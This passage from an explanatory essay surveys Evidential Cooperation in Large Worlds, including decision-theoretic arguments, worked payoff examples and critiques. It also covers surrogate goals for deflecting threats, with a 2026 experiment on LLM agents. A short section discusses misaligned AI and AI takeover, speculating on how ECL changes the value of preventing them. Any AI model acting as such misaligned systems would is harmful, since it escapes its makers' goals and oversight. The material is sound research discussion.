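Several independent theories support the first premise. Oesterheld uses "multiverse" for any universe or collection of universes with enough agents in it, including a single universe that is infinite in space. In 2003, the cosmologist Max Tegmark called a spatially infinite universe the simplest and most popular model. An endless cycle of expansion and collapse would also qualify, as would the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which 10% to 50% of physicists accepted in informal polls. The premise holds if any one of these theories is true. Oesterheld adds that someone who gives a large universe a probability of just 50% should still act mostly as if it were real, because their choice matters far more if it is. This reasoning fails for people who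 want to raise *average* welfare, since they have more influence in a small universe.

The argument also faces a problem if the universe contains infinitely many agents. The total amount of good may then be infinite whatever anyone does, in which case agents can't choose between actions by comparing totals. Oesterheld expects a solution to preserve most conclusions drawn from finite cases, but he does not have one. The problem is worse under modal realism, the view that every possible world exists, because everything possible then happens somewhere regardless of what anyone chooses.

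Oesterheld supports the second premise by pointing out that decision theories concern how agents should pursue their goals, not which goals they should have. Twenty sadists playing Hofstadter's game for hours of torture would have the same reason to cooperate as people playing for money. Yudkowsky and Tomasik agree that considerations beyond causation matter to decisions, but their values differ greatly. Human history gives little support to the reply a moral realist might make, that all rational agents eventually arrive at the same values and so would have little to trade. How common superrational reasoning is remains harder to say, and the results of Hofstadter's game give little reason to think it is common.

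The third premise is less plausible on Earth, where people usually have better evidence about each other than their own choices provide. In one of Oesterheld's examples, a postal worker with an excellent record of predicting replies to Hofstadter's letters tells a participant that 18 of the other 19 will defect. The participant's own reply is then almost no further evidence about the others' replies, so the reason to cooperate disappears. Nobody can send us such news about distant civilisations, so our own choices may be among the best evidence we have about theirs.

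This evidence may still be weak, but Oesterheld replies that the number of agents makes up for it. Suppose that 99.99% of agents are not correlated with us at all, and that the rest number a billion. If our compromising makes each of the billion one percentage point more likely to compromise, we can expect ten million more to do so. He argues that some increase is nearly certain with so many largely independent agents, so compromising is not a gamble on a tiny chance of an enormous reward.

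Oesterheld argues that if we learned that one randomly chosen agent had compromised, we would raise our estimate of how many others do. This is his answer to the worry that other agents tend to do the opposite of what we do. There is also a mathematical limit on disagreement. If A always does the opposite of B, and B the opposite of C, then A and C always do the same. If compromising counts as 1 and refusing as 0, the average covariance (a measure of how far two quantities vary together) between pairs in a group of *n* agents can be as high as 1/4 but cannot fall below −1/(4(*n* − 1)), which is close to zero in a large group.

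The fourth premise depends on what agents want and what they can do. Oesterheld imagines someone who cares only about reducing suffering and lives in a world where little suffering remains. This person can add 1 unit to their own goal, or 100 units to the goals of agents elsewhere who value art, science and happy lives. In another world, someone who values art has made everything interesting and could relieve a great deal of suffering with little effort. Each of them would rather have the other's help than the small gain they give up.

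There are no such gains if a queen wants only paperclips, a king in another universe wants only staples, and each has a hundred tons of steel. Every staple the queen makes uses steel she could have made into a paperclip. Compromise is also impossible with agents who care only about their own species in their own region, because nothing we do here affects anything they value. Even where we can help other agents, we need some idea of what they want. Oesterheld thinks that evolution and human history provide weak evidence about this, and that future researchers or AI systems could do better.

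### A worked example

Consider two agents who will never be in contact. Each must choose between a selfish project, worth 1 by its maker's values and 0 by the other's, and a compromise project, worth 0.8 by the values of each. The first agent's payoffs are:

| First agent's project | Other agent compromises | Other agent is selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Compromise | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Selfish | 1.8 | 1 |

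This is a prisoner's dilemma. The selfish project is worth 0.2 more to the first agent whatever the other does, but both get 1.6 if they compromise and only 1 if they do not. Let p be the probability that the other agent compromises if the first does, and q the probability that the other compromises if the first is selfish. Then:

EU(compromise) = 0.8 + 0.8p

EU(selfish) = 1 + 0.8q

Compromise is better if 0.8(p − q) is greater than 0.2, so the probability that the other agent compromises must be more than 0.25 higher given compromise than given selfishness. If p is 0.6 and q is 0.3, compromise is worth 1.28 and selfishness 1.24. If p stays at 0.6 but q is 0.4, selfishness is worth 1.32 and is the better choice.

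Oesterheld derives the same kind of threshold for a choice between keeping a benefit *b* for oneself and giving the other agent a benefit *B*. Writing C for cooperating and D for defecting, one should cooperate if:

B > b / (P(C | C) − P(C | D))

Here P(C | D) is the probability that the other agent cooperates, given that one defects. If each agent is 80% likely to match the other's choice, *B* must be more than 5/3 times *b*. In the example above, compromising gives up 0.2 to provide 0.8, four times as much, so the difference in probability must be more than a quarter.

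A threshold of 0.25 is high for strangers in different galaxies, but it falls as the number of agents grows. Suppose that 1,000 distant agents have the second agent's values, and that each would add 0.8 to the first agent's goals by compromising. The first agent's compromise then needs to raise the probability that each of them compromises by only about 0.00025. This assumes that nobody else shares the first agent's values. If others do, compromising is also evidence that they are giving up 0.2 each, and those losses grow with their number too. Large numbers alone then don't justify compromising, because the result depends on whether the first agent's choice is better evidence about agents with different values or about agents with the same values.

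### Which decision theories support it

ECL does not depend on FDT in particular. Oesterheld writes in his paper that superrationality does not require one particular alternative to CDT but "works in most of them", and he tries to remain neutral between them. He lists EDT as the classic alternative, then FDT, TDT and UDT among newer ones, along with Spohn's theory. *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* (DiGiovanni 2025) likewise describes ECL as an idea for anyone who endorses "an acausal decision theory". A reader who met ECL through LessWrong could easily take it for an application of FDT, because Oesterheld sought readers for his draft there in a post, *Invitation to comment on a draft on multiverse-wide cooperation*, whose full title names FDT first among the "alternatives to causal decision theory (FDT/UDT/EDT/...)".

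EDT gives the shortest argument for cooperation. The probabilities p and q in the example are then ordinary conditional probabilities, and it does not matter why the two choices are correlated. Oesterheld derives his threshold for cooperation from such probabilities, but he adds that doing something only for a particular reason gives no evidence about agents who do not care about that reason. If people compromise because of the argument for superrationality, they learn nothing about agents who have never heard of it or who reject it. An evidentialist who accepts Eells's version of the tickle defence may reject even this restricted argument for cooperation, because the defence also weakens the link between a choice and a prediction in Newcomb's problem.

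FDT requires more than correlation. For an FDT agent, p is the probability that the other agent would compromise if its own decision function returned "compromise", and q is the probability if it returned "selfish". Oesterheld thinks that superrational agents meet this requirement because two agents with the same decision algorithm are connected logically, whereas in cases like the smoking lesion a common cause, such as a gene, produces both the choice and the disease. He concludes that an agent can disregard the evidence its choice gives about a gene and still cooperate with similar agents.

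That answer works for agents with identical algorithms in the same situation, but the argument relies on huge numbers of agents who resemble us only loosely. An alien with other goals, beliefs and observations gives its decision function different inputs, and the 2017 formula for FDT varies the function's output for only one set of inputs. The FDT agent's graph would therefore need another link between its own output and the alien's. One could add this link by treating both agents as answering the same abstract question, whether to compromise with agents who reason alike. But this raises the problem of the imperfect copy again, and FDT has no agreed way to measure such a link. If distant agents tend to compromise only because similar evolutionary pressures gave them similar temperaments, the correlation can count in favor of compromise under EDT but not under FDT.

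The revised UDT is better at handling differences in what agents observe, because it evaluates a whole policy. But the other agents must still implement the same algorithm, or one close enough to it. The argument for ECL therefore holds under FDT and UDT for agents who reason similarly enough, but it is less certain how widely it applies than under EDT.

CDT recommends the selfish project because nothing the first agent does can affect the other, so p and q are equal and selfishness is always worth 0.2 more. Oesterheld finds a partial exception. Just as followers of CDT would commit to one-boxing if they could do so before the prediction, they would commit to cooperating with any copies that someone was about to make of them. If the many-worlds interpretation is true, near-copies of everyone arise constantly, so a follower of CDT has some reason to make a general commitment now. That commitment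 would cover only agents who branch off later, not aliens who already exist. Oesterheld also suggests that people who favour CDT but are unsure of it should give ECL some weight.

| Theory | What must exceed 0.25 in the example | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | The increase in the other's probability of compromising, given that one compromises | Compromise, if the correlation is strong enough |
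| FDT | The increase on supposing that one's decision function returned "compromise" | Compromise with agents whose reasoning is similar enough, though nobody can yet measure this |
| CDT | The increase that one's act causes, which is zero | Be selfish, apart from earlier commitments that cover future copies |

### What it takes from the MIRI theories

Evidentialists could accept the basic argument without relying on ideas from LessWrong. The MIRI theories matter more for one of Oesterheld's additions, that agents should settle the terms of a compromise without updating on who turns out to benefit.

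In his example, two agents who reason identically will each control part of a distant cake machine. The first likes strawberry cake twice as much as vanilla, and the second has the opposite preference. Tomorrow they will learn which flavour the machine makes. Each can then either send cake to themselves or send 20% more to the other. Suppose that each controls one cake, that the flavours are equally likely, and that a cake is worth 2 to the agent who prefers its flavour and 1 to the other. If both keep their own cake, each has an expected value of 1.5. If both send their cake to whoever prefers the flavour, that agent gets 2.2 cakes, worth 4.4, and the other gets nothing, so each has an expected value of 2.2.

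The machine turns out to make vanilla, so the first agent now knows that keeping to the plan means getting nothing. As in counterfactual mugging, the plan was best beforehand but is a pure loss for one side afterwards. Oesterheld still recommends keeping to it. He calls UDT the most notable theory with this feature built in, but he defends the feature by asking what one would have committed to earlier. He cites Meacham and writers from LessWrong for that defence. He doubts the issue will often arise in practice, since learning that a compromise favours other values would require reliable knowledge of the whole multiverse.

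### Cooperation without checking or repayment

Writers on LessWrong had already discussed "acausal trade", in which agents who cannot interact cooperate by modelling each other. In the usual version, each agent knows the other's source code, or something like it, and cooperates only if the other does. This can lead to an endless loop, because the first agent must predict the second, who must predict the first. Löb's theorem allows two FairBots, programs that cooperate if they can prove the other will, to avoid this loop. Oesterheld treats superrationality as a special case of acausal trade in which knowing that two agents are similar replaces this mutual modelling. Humans, who have no detailed models of aliens, can therefore use superrationality, whereas discussions of acausal trade usually concern superintelligent AI.

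An agent who practises ECL therefore never checks whether anyone has kept their side of a bargain, and the agents it helps need not be able to help it in return. In Oesterheld's "donation ladder", each person on a long list chooses between giving the next person $5 and keeping $2, without knowing their own position. Nobody can repay the person before them, but because they all reason alike, someone who gives can expect that the person before them gave too, and so expects to receive $5 instead of keeping $2.

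The scheme can break down if people know their positions. The first person has nobody above them, so they keep the $2. The second person can work this out and does the same, and so on down the list. An updateless agent would still give, because giving was the best policy before anyone knew their position.

The same reasoning can extend to agents in worlds one does not care about. Oesterheld describes Luca, who cares only about conscious experience and believes that computation alone cannot produce it. Luca also thinks other universes consist entirely of computation, so nothing that happens there matters to him. Their inhabitants can still reason about Newcomb's problem and may care about what happens in Luca's world. Oesterheld thinks Luca should help them if he can do so with little sacrifice, because this makes it more likely that agents elsewhere whom he cannot help will promote what he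 values.

Pretending to cooperate is pointless in this kind of arrangement. In ordinary dealings, a person can gain by seeming helpful without actually helping. Here, distant agents never see the pretence, and someone who makes only a token effort should expect similar agents to do the same.

### What it asks of those who accept it

Oesterheld's conclusion is more demanding than an occasional favour to aliens. He argues that each participant should act on a single compromise utility function:

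u* = λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + … + λₙuₙ

Each u is one participant's utility function, and each λ is the weight it receives. A theorem of the economist John Harsanyi leads to this form if the compromise ranks one prospect above another only when at least one participant does too. Oesterheld argues that participants should not give their own values extra weight, because those who do would miss opportunities for further trade, but he has no formal proof of this.

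The weights are hard to set because utility functions have no common scale. The seemingly fair method of putting everyone's on a scale from 0 to 1 could lead a millionaire to give half their resources to a beggar's goals, and the millionaire might do better with no compromise at all. Oesterheld would prefer weights that give every participant the same expected gain, though he leaves open how to measure that gain.

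This makes ECL different from ordinary altruism. ECL gives far more weight to the goals of a superrational billionaire than to those of a superrational beggar, because the billionaire has more to offer. Young children, animals and convinced followers of CDT receive no weight of their own, since they do not reason superrationally. Oesterheld still cares about their welfare, but for moral reasons separate from ECL. People can take part only if they care about what happens beyond their own lives and in regions they will never see.

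Since nobody knows the distant agents' values in detail, his practical advice is tentative and fairly general. He suggests that people favour concerns that many kinds of agents are likely to share over loyalty to a particular nation or religion, encourage moral reflection and a mixture of values, and help opposing groups on Earth to cooperate. He also argues that someone who cares unusually strongly about suffering should not try to push their society's values in that direction at the expense of other superrational agents' concerns, because people with the opposite priorities would then be more likely to do the same elsewhere.

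Oesterheld thinks the most valuable step may be ensuring that future superintelligent AI systems reason correctly about decision theory, because they could learn far more than humans about what distant agents want. He is wary of giving such a system the compromise values directly. If the argument for ECL is wrong, the system would use resources on the goals of aliens who give nothing in return. A system with its makers' values and a sound decision theory could work out whether to compromise.

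## How strong the correlation is, and whether it can guide action

Anyone who accepts Oesterheld's argument for ECL still has to decide which compromise to aim for, and how far their own choice is evidence of what agents with different values choose. Treutlein's *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023, mostly written in 2018) works out the choice of compromise in detail but takes the correlation between agents' choices as given. Critics argue that this correlation is too fragile, or too concentrated among agents who share one's values, for ECL to change what anyone should do.

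### Agreeing without negotiating

Treutlein treats ECL as a bargaining problem in which the participants have to settle on the same compromise without communicating. He therefore looks for a focal point, an option that people choose because they expect others to choose it too. He thinks reasoners elsewhere are more likely to find a compromise if it follows from simple and plausible principles.

Treutlein agrees with Oesterheld that all participants should maximise the same weighted sum of their utility functions, because agents who use different weights will generally miss trades that would benefit everyone. But he rejects one of Oesterheld's suggestions for setting the weights, rescaling the utility functions to have equal variance. In his counterexample, one agent can give up 1 unit to provide another with 3, and the other has nothing useful to offer in return. Equal variances lead the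 first agent to make the sacrifice, so it would do better not to take part.

Treutlein favours the Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. Let dᵢ be what agent i gets without any cooperation, called the disagreement point, and xᵢ what it gets under a compromise. The solution is the achievable compromise that maximises the product of everyone's gains:

(x₁ − d₁) × (x₂ − d₂) × … × (xₙ − dₙ)

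In a case that Treutlein adapts from Stuart Armstrong, Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5. Each can divide their units between Alice's goals and Bob's. Every unit spent on Alice's goals is worth 1 to her. Bob's goals have diminishing returns in each place, so s units spent there are worth √(2s) to him. If both are selfish, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets √10, or about 3.16. If Alice spends A on her own goals and Bob spends B on hers, the Nash bargaining solution maximises:

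(A + B − 10) × (√(2(10 − A)) + √(2(5 − B)) − √10)

The maximum is at about A = 8.15 and B = 3.15. Alice and Bob then each spend 1.85 units on Bob's goals, which is efficient because the first units spent in each place do him the most good. Alice ends up with 11.31 and Bob with 3.84, so both gain.

### Dependency equilibria

Nothing enforces this bargain. In a Nash equilibrium, the usual standard in game theory, no agent can do better by changing only its own act. The bargain fails this test because Alice would gain by taking back her 1.85 units, and only mutual selfishness passes it.

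Treutlein therefore uses an idea from Spohn, the philosopher who came to defend one-boxing on causal grounds. A dependency equilibrium is a probability distribution over everyone's acts in which each agent's acts are best by the standard of EDT. For every act a that agent i might perform, and every alternative b:

E(Uᵢ | a) ≥ E(Uᵢ | b)

Here E(Uᵢ | a) is the agent's expected utility conditional on doing a. It is undefined if a has probability zero, so the full definition uses a sequence of distributions that give every act positive probability and converge to the equilibrium.

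Suppose Alice and Bob are each nearly certain that both will keep to the bargain, and each thinks that if they themselves did anything else, the other would act selfishly. Alice then expects 11.31 from keeping to the bargain and at most 10 from any other act. Bob expects 3.84 from keeping to it and at most 3.16 from any other act, so the bargain is a dependency equilibrium.

However, the same reasoning supports almost any bargain. Generalising a result of Spohn's, Treutlein proves that an outcome is a dependency equilibrium whenever everyone does at least as well as under mutual selfishness. A bargain that gave Alice nearly all the gains would also qualify. Some outcomes that are worse than mutual selfishness for one party can qualify too. In one of Treutlein's examples, players choose threats to improve their bargaining positions, and one of them ends up with 2.75 instead of 3.

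A dependency equilibrium shows that a set of beliefs about correlation is consistent with acting on those beliefs, but gives no reason to hold them. Treutlein finds that if the agents' acts are independent, the only dependency equilibria are ordinary Nash equilibria, and the case for cooperating disappears.

### What the gains depend on

Real participants would not know whom they were dealing with. Treutlein therefore assigns each civilisation a type, which covers its values and its opportunities to help others. If there are n agents, the expected utility of an agent of type t is:

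EU(t) = c(t, t) + (n − 1) · Σ p(t′ | t) · c(t′, t)

Here c(t′, t) is what an agent of type t′ contributes to the goals of type t, and p(t′ | t) is the probability, for an agent of type t, that any given other agent is of type t′. When n is very large, the first term hardly matters, because what an agent does for its own goals is negligible compared with what everyone else does for them, including distant agents who share those goals. An agent gains from compromise if the expected help from other types exceeds what agents of its own type give up.

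The number of other agents can determine whether cooperating is better than acting selfishly. Suppose there are two equally common types of agent, and everyone is certain to choose alike. A cooperative act is worth 2 to each type, and a selfish act is worth 3 to the agent's own type and nothing to the other. With one other agent, cooperating is worth 2 + 2 = 4 to the agent's type, and acting selfishly is worth 3 + ½ × 3 = 4.5 in expectation. With ten others, cooperating is worth 22 and acting selfishly 18.

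The gains shrink as an agent becomes more confident that others share its values. How fast depends on how quickly returns to resources diminish. Treutlein's formulas for two types who follow the Nash bargaining solution give these gains, as a percentage of what an agent's type could achieve for itself:

| Probability that another agent shares one's values | Gain with square-root returns | Gain with logarithmic returns and a billion units of resources |
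|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 93% |
| 75% | 5% | 30% |
| 90% | 0.6% | 9% |

With square-root returns, the gains fall for two reasons. An agent who thinks the other type is rarer expects less help from it and has less reason to help it, which Armstrong had called a "double decrease". With logarithmic returns, an agent's last units do so little for its own goals that it can still gain by trading them with a type it considers rare.

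Treutlein also shows that doubting whether another type reasons superrationally has the same effect as believing that type is rarer. The table therefore applies to correlation as well as to the number of agents. If 90% of the agents correlated with us share our values, we gain little from ECL in the square-root case, no matter how many other agents exist.

### Compromises that some participants would leave

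Some participants may do better by cooperating only among themselves. In one of Treutlein's examples, three agents each get 3 if they are selfish. The first two are good at helping each other and could get 5 each by leaving the third out. Under the Nash bargaining solution, they get only 4.33 each, while the third, who can do little for them, gets 5.67, so the first two have no reason to keep cooperating with the third.

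In another example, no stable compromise leaves everyone at least as well off as they would be if all acted selfishly. Two agents get 5 each from their separate projects, which also benefit a third agent, who gets 15. If the two switch to a project they both value, they get 8 each and the third gets 5. Treutlein proves that stable outcomes always exist if each agent's contributions simply add up. But some stable outcomes, as in this example, leave an agent worse off than if nobody had cooperated, and that agent would have no reason to welcome the spread of ECL.

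The example also casts doubt on using mutual selfishness as the disagreement point. Because the civilisations don't negotiate, it is unclear what counts as failing to agree, and they could make different assumptions about it. Treutlein suggests an alternative based on the worst an agent could suffer while others form their own alliances, but he doesn't settle which disagreement point to use.

His other assumptions are also demanding. He assumes a finite number of agents, although he thinks the kind of universe most likely to support ECL is infinite. He also assumes that all agents start from the same probabilities about who exists, and that each agent's utility is a sum across regions, which excludes anyone who wants to raise average welfare. He presents the work as a contribution to theory, not a model ready for use.

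He also describes a circularity. An agent can't first work out how its choice correlates with other agents' choices and then choose, because the others are trying to work out the same thing about it, and their conclusions affect the correlation. Max Daniel, who commented on a draft, linked this difficulty to his scepticism about ECL's practical implications for humans.

### Whether correlated agents share one's values

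DiGiovanni doubts that ECL can guide the actions of humans or early AI systems, and probably also those of advanced superintelligences. The essay sketches a model of decision-making in which agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. In that model, someone who compromises learns mainly that their distant allies are making sacrifices too.

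Jim Buhler makes a related argument, step by step, in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, written in 2023. He later posted it with a warning that it might not reflect his current views and that DiGiovanni had made the same case better. Buhler accepts that people should in theory practise ECL, but he argues that it changes what they do only if some of the agents correlated with them have different values. People must also be able to find out what those values are, how common each is among the correlated agents, and how to serve them.

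Oesterheld had tried to learn about those values by asking what superrational agents in general are likely to want. Buhler reconstructs the reasoning as follows:

1. The agents correlated with us have values roughly representative of all superrational agents.
2. We have some clues about what superrational agents value.
3. We therefore have some clues about what the agents correlated with us value.

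Buhler grants that we have such clues but denies that the correlated agents are representative. He argues that two agents' decisions are correlated only if the agents have compatible decision theories, similar ways of processing information, and compatible evidence. Agents who meet all these conditions probably have similar origins, just as animals that look and behave alike usually have a common ancestor. Similar origins also tend to produce similar values.

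He considers a weaker version of the argument that requires only the correlated agents with different values to be representative. He finds this no more plausible, since an agent with other values would still have had to follow one of the few paths that lead to thinking as we do. We would also need to know how many such agents there are relative to correlated agents who share our values. Without that knowledge, he thinks, someone trying to help alien values is more likely to waste resources than to gain from trade.

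Buhler stresses how fragile correlation is. The same person might respond differently to an argument depending on their mood or on who presents it, so even their choices on two different days may not be correlated. But this alone doesn't favour selfishness, because anything that easily breaks the correlation between a person's own choices will also break the correlation between their choices and those of most agents who share their values. Buhler also treats decisions as either correlated or not, for simplicity, but a slight correlation can be enough if there are enough agents. His objection therefore depends mostly on the claim about origins.

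Nguyen and Aldred (2024), in *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, defend ECL but agree that this comparison is crucial. They use "acausal influence" for the amount by which one agent's choice makes another's more likely. In their toy model there are a million agents, of whom 10,000 share your values. You can defect by taking $1 for your own values, or cooperate by dividing $3 equally among all million agents. Your choice changes the probability that another agent does the same by 0.002 if they share your values and by 0.001 if they don't. The expected money going to your values is:

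| Where the money comes from | If you defect | If you cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Your own act | $1.00 | $0.03 |
| Others with your values | $20.00 | $0.60 |
| Agents with different values | $0 | $29.70 |
| Total | $21.00 | $30.33 |

Cooperating is better here, but with these payoffs, defecting becomes better once your influence on agents with different values falls to about a third of your influence on agents who share your values.

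Nguyen and Aldred add that there are reasons to think people can use only a small fraction of their total acausal influence. They argue that in a large enough population, only the ratio between the two influences matters, so weakening both equally would not change the recommendation. But if both influences in their example were a hundred times smaller with the same population, defecting would be worth $1.20 and cooperating about $0.33, because the dollar in hand would outweigh the effects of acausal influence. Multiplying the population by a hundred would restore the original result.

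They expect enough correlation across values because they think good reasoning tends to converge. If there is one correct way to reason, capable agents should tend to find it. Even if there is not, successful agents may come to reason in similarly effective ways. Some of them will accept cooperation in the twin prisoner's dilemma and go on to discover something like ECL.

Nguyen and Aldred also reply to the worry that distant agents face quite different choices. An agent can treat its decision as the single abstract question of whether to commit to cooperating with others who practise ECL. Two civilisations with nothing else in common could both face that question. As in Oesterheld's donation ladder, they don't need to be able to help each other directly.

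This makes it more plausible that agents with different values are correlated at all, but it does not determine the ratio. Everyone may face the same abstract question, but an agent's answer may depend on its temperament, its training and the arguments it has encountered, and these may vary with its values. Nguyen and Aldred call the ratio "highly contested" and take no joint position on it, though Nguyen thinks it is high enough for ECL to matter.

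In *Implications of evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Finnveden (2023) writes that the case for ECL looks much the same whatever one's values, which suggests that a person's choice is equally good evidence about everyone who considers ECL. But it may be better evidence about people who closely resemble that person, including in their values. Weighing these arguments, he tentatively estimates that his decisions are at least 10% as much evidence about people with different values as about people who share his. He concludes that he should care at least 10% as much about their values as about his own.

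At 10%, cooperating in Nguyen and Aldred's example would be worth about $6.60, against $21 for defecting. Each cooperator would have to distribute almost $10, instead of $3, before cooperating was worth more than defecting. Finnveden's figure is a minimum and a personal judgement, but if the true ratio is near it, ECL would still give a reason to help other values, though only when helping requires little sacrifice. DiGiovanni's objection is stronger if the ratio is much lower, or if nobody can estimate it well enough to tell.

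### What would follow, and where AI comes in

Finnveden addresses people with what he calls "universe-wide" values, for whom effects on distant parts of the universe would outweigh effects nearby if they could have both. He thinks most decisions can wait even for these people, because future actors will know more about what others value and will be deciding what to do with resources far beyond Earth. He is therefore most interested in whether those actors, including AI systems, will handle ECL well.

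An AI system that follows EDT can lose by learning too much too early, because its choices are no longer evidence about facts it already knows. It might also make rash commitments in a race to commit before others do. Finnveden suggests that it may be good to keep early AI systems from thinking about these topics until they and their developers are more competent.

ECL should also make people less concerned about which universe-wide values prevail on Earth. Suppose two factions can either fight each other for influence or invest in something both value. Someone who invests in the shared good gains evidence that distant members of both factions do the same. But Finnveden finds few important conflicts of this kind. He doesn't think competition between AI companies, or between the United States and China, is mainly a contest between universe-wide values. His best example is the relationship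 between people who prioritize creating good futures and people who prioritize preventing suffering, since some on each side have thought about ECL.

The correlation could also change priorities within a person's own values. Suppose ten times as many agents share someone's idea of suffering as share their idea of a good future, but the first group is on average half as correlated with that person. Work against suffering then becomes five times as valuable relative to work toward a good future. Both inputs are guesses about the agents in the universe.

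The largest effect Finnveden proposes concerns misaligned AI, meaning AI that doesn't share its makers' goals. He estimates that ECL could make it 1.5 to 10 times as valuable to ensure that such a system would treat alien civilisations well. ECL has a smaller effect on the value of preventing human extinction from other causes. If humanity died out, aliens might eventually use some of the space it would have settled, which would offset part of the loss for anyone who gives weight to alien values. Finnveden doubts that this would halve the value of preventing extinction.

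He is less sure whether people should cooperate with distant misaligned AI systems themselves. Their minds and circumstances probably differ from ours more than those of evolved aliens do, so our choices are weaker evidence about theirs. If the correlation were strong enough, an AI takeover would be slightly less bad, because the AI that took over might pursue values that some of those distant systems share. Again, he thinks this would probably not halve the value of preventing a takeover.

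Nguyen and Aldred likewise conclude that the main practical lesson may be to build AI systems that cooperate with other value systems, whether or not the AI systems share human goals. This partly answers Buhler, because one can encourage a general willingness to cooperate without knowing what any particular alien wants. Treutlein is more guarded. He writes that large potential gains would make it more important for AI systems to share humans' considered views on decision theory, but that promoting ECL could also worsen other risks from advanced AI.

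The Center on Long-Term Risk's overview of ECL lists work from 2017 and 2018, then nothing until 2023, when Treutlein's report and Finnveden's posts appeared. Nguyen and Aldred knew of no organisation devoted to ECL, and named the Center as perhaps the best option for anyone hoping to be hired to work on it. ECL is no longer among the Center's research priorities, and the overview doesn't explain why. The Center includes among its research DiGiovanni's essay, which suggests that ECL may not be action-guiding, but the overview doesn't connect the essay with the change in priorities.

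## Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements

Unlike ECL, surrogate goals are still actively researched at the Center on Long-Term Risk. Oesterheld proposed them in unpublished work in 2016, according to the center's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, and Tobias Baumann named and published the idea a year later. A surrogate goal is meant to reduce the harm done when someone carries out a threat. The threatener has to know about the goal, whereas ECL concerns agents who will never learn anything about each other.

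### Baumann's proposal

In Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017), Alice wants money but cares more about staying alive, and Bob may threaten to kill her unless she pays him. Alice therefore gives herself a pointless extra goal, which is to prevent the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across, and she makes this desire strong. Her utility function changes from U to U′ = U + V, where V represents her aversion to the sphere. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere instead. Alice may still pay him, but if she refuses and he carries out the threat, nobody dies.

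People can't easily change their goals in this way, although Baumann suggests that strong reactions to the burning of flags or holy books may work similarly. The proposal is mainly for AI systems, whose designers could include a surrogate goal from the start. The system's owner doesn't have to share the goal.

Suppose an AI delegate gives in to a threat with probability 0.6, which costs its owner 3. Otherwise the threatener carries out the threat, which costs the owner 10. The owner's expected loss is:

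0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 10 = 5.8

If the threatener targets a worthless surrogate and the delegate responds as before, the expected loss is:

0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.8

The owner still loses whatever the delegate hands over. The saving comes entirely from the threats that the threatener carries out.

### What must stay the same for the threatener

Suppose the threatener gains the 3 that the owner loses when the delegate gives in, and loses 1 by carrying out the threat when the delegate refuses. A threat is then worth 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 1 = 1.4 to the threatener. Baumann calls a surrogate goal "threatener-neutral" if it leaves this value unchanged. The simplest way to achieve this is for the delegate to give in as often and hand over as much as before, and for the threatener to lose as much by carrying out the surrogate threat as the original one.

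If the two threats are worth exactly the same to the threatener, the threatener has no reason to prefer the surrogate. In its 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk therefore proposes making the surrogate a slightly better target. The delegate would be as likely to give in to a surrogate threat as to an ordinary threat that is slightly worse for the threatener to carry out.

A policy of never giving in would make threats less valuable to threateners. Baumann worries that they might punish people for adopting such a policy by targeting what those people really care about. A neutral surrogate goal leaves threateners no worse off, so they have no reason to discourage it.

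### How a surrogate goal can fail

If the threatener doesn't believe in the surrogate goal, or ignores it, the threat will target the original goal. The owner's expected loss is then 5.8, the same as without the surrogate goal, as long as the delegate responds to ordinary threats as it did before.

It may be hard to make the surrogate goal believable. Baumann's follow-up, *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* (2018), explains that people infer others' goals from their behaviour. Someone who constantly avoids danger evidently wants to live. But a good surrogate goal should affect behaviour only when there is a threat, so Alice should never spend anything on preventing platinum spheres. She could waste some resources to prove that she means it, or, if she is an AI system, her designers could make her goals open to inspection.

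The goal also fails if the delegate takes surrogate threats less seriously than ordinary ones. If it gives in to them only half the time, they are worth 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1 to the threatener, who will go back to ordinary threats, which are worth 1.4. If the delegate instead gives in 90% of the time, surrogate threats are worth 2.6. The owner then loses only 2.7 per threat, down from 5.8, but should expect more threats because each is worth almost twice as much to the threatener.

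Even if the delegate responds correctly, a surrogate goal can attract more threats, for instance because making a sphere is legal and murder is not, and these extra threats can cancel out the benefit. If the owner loses 1.8 per threat, they are worse off than before once there are more than about 3.2 times as many threats. If the delegate gives in 90% of the time, slightly more than twice as many threats are enough to make the owner worse off.

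The owner may also misjudge the threatener's costs. Suppose making the sphere actually costs this threatener 2. A surrogate threat is then worth only 1.0, so the threatener prefers the original target. To make the two equally attractive, the delegate would have to give in to surrogate threats 68% of the time, raising the owner's expected loss from 1.8 to 2.04. Giving in more often deflects more threats but increases the expected loss from each one. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models this trade-off mathematically.

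A threatener who wants to apply as much pressure as possible might threaten both to kill Alice and to make the sphere. Baumann suggests making Alice's aversion grow with the size of the sphere, so that the threatener can increase the pressure by threatening to make a bigger one. A threat to kill Alice also puts pressure on her relatives. If they have chosen different surrogate goals, a threat to make her sphere does not, so Bob might prefer the death threat.

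### An experiment with language models

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested whether language models can respond to ordinary and surrogate threats in the same way. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat, such as spending $100 on advertisements attacking the user's business, and a surrogate threat to burn the same amount of money. They compared how often a model gave in to each kind.

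Explaining surrogate goals to the model and asking it to adopt one worked poorly. A three-step method did much better. The model decides whether the message contains a surrogate threat, rewrites it as the corresponding ordinary threat, and then responds to the rewritten version in a fresh conversation that doesn't mention surrogate goals. Further training on suitable responses did slightly better still at making the model respond to surrogate threats as it does to ordinary ones, but the three-step method had fewer side effects. In situations where money might burn for reasons unrelated to threats, it changed the model's behaviour by at most 1–5%, depending on the model, compared with about 9% for further training.

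The experiment used older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. By default, some of them never gave in to threats and many gave in to pointless ones, so Oesterheld and colleagues first had to instruct them to respond more sensibly. The results suggest that a delegate can respond equally to both threats, but they don't show that a threatener would choose the surrogate, because the scenarios fixed which threat the model received.

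### Safe Pareto improvements

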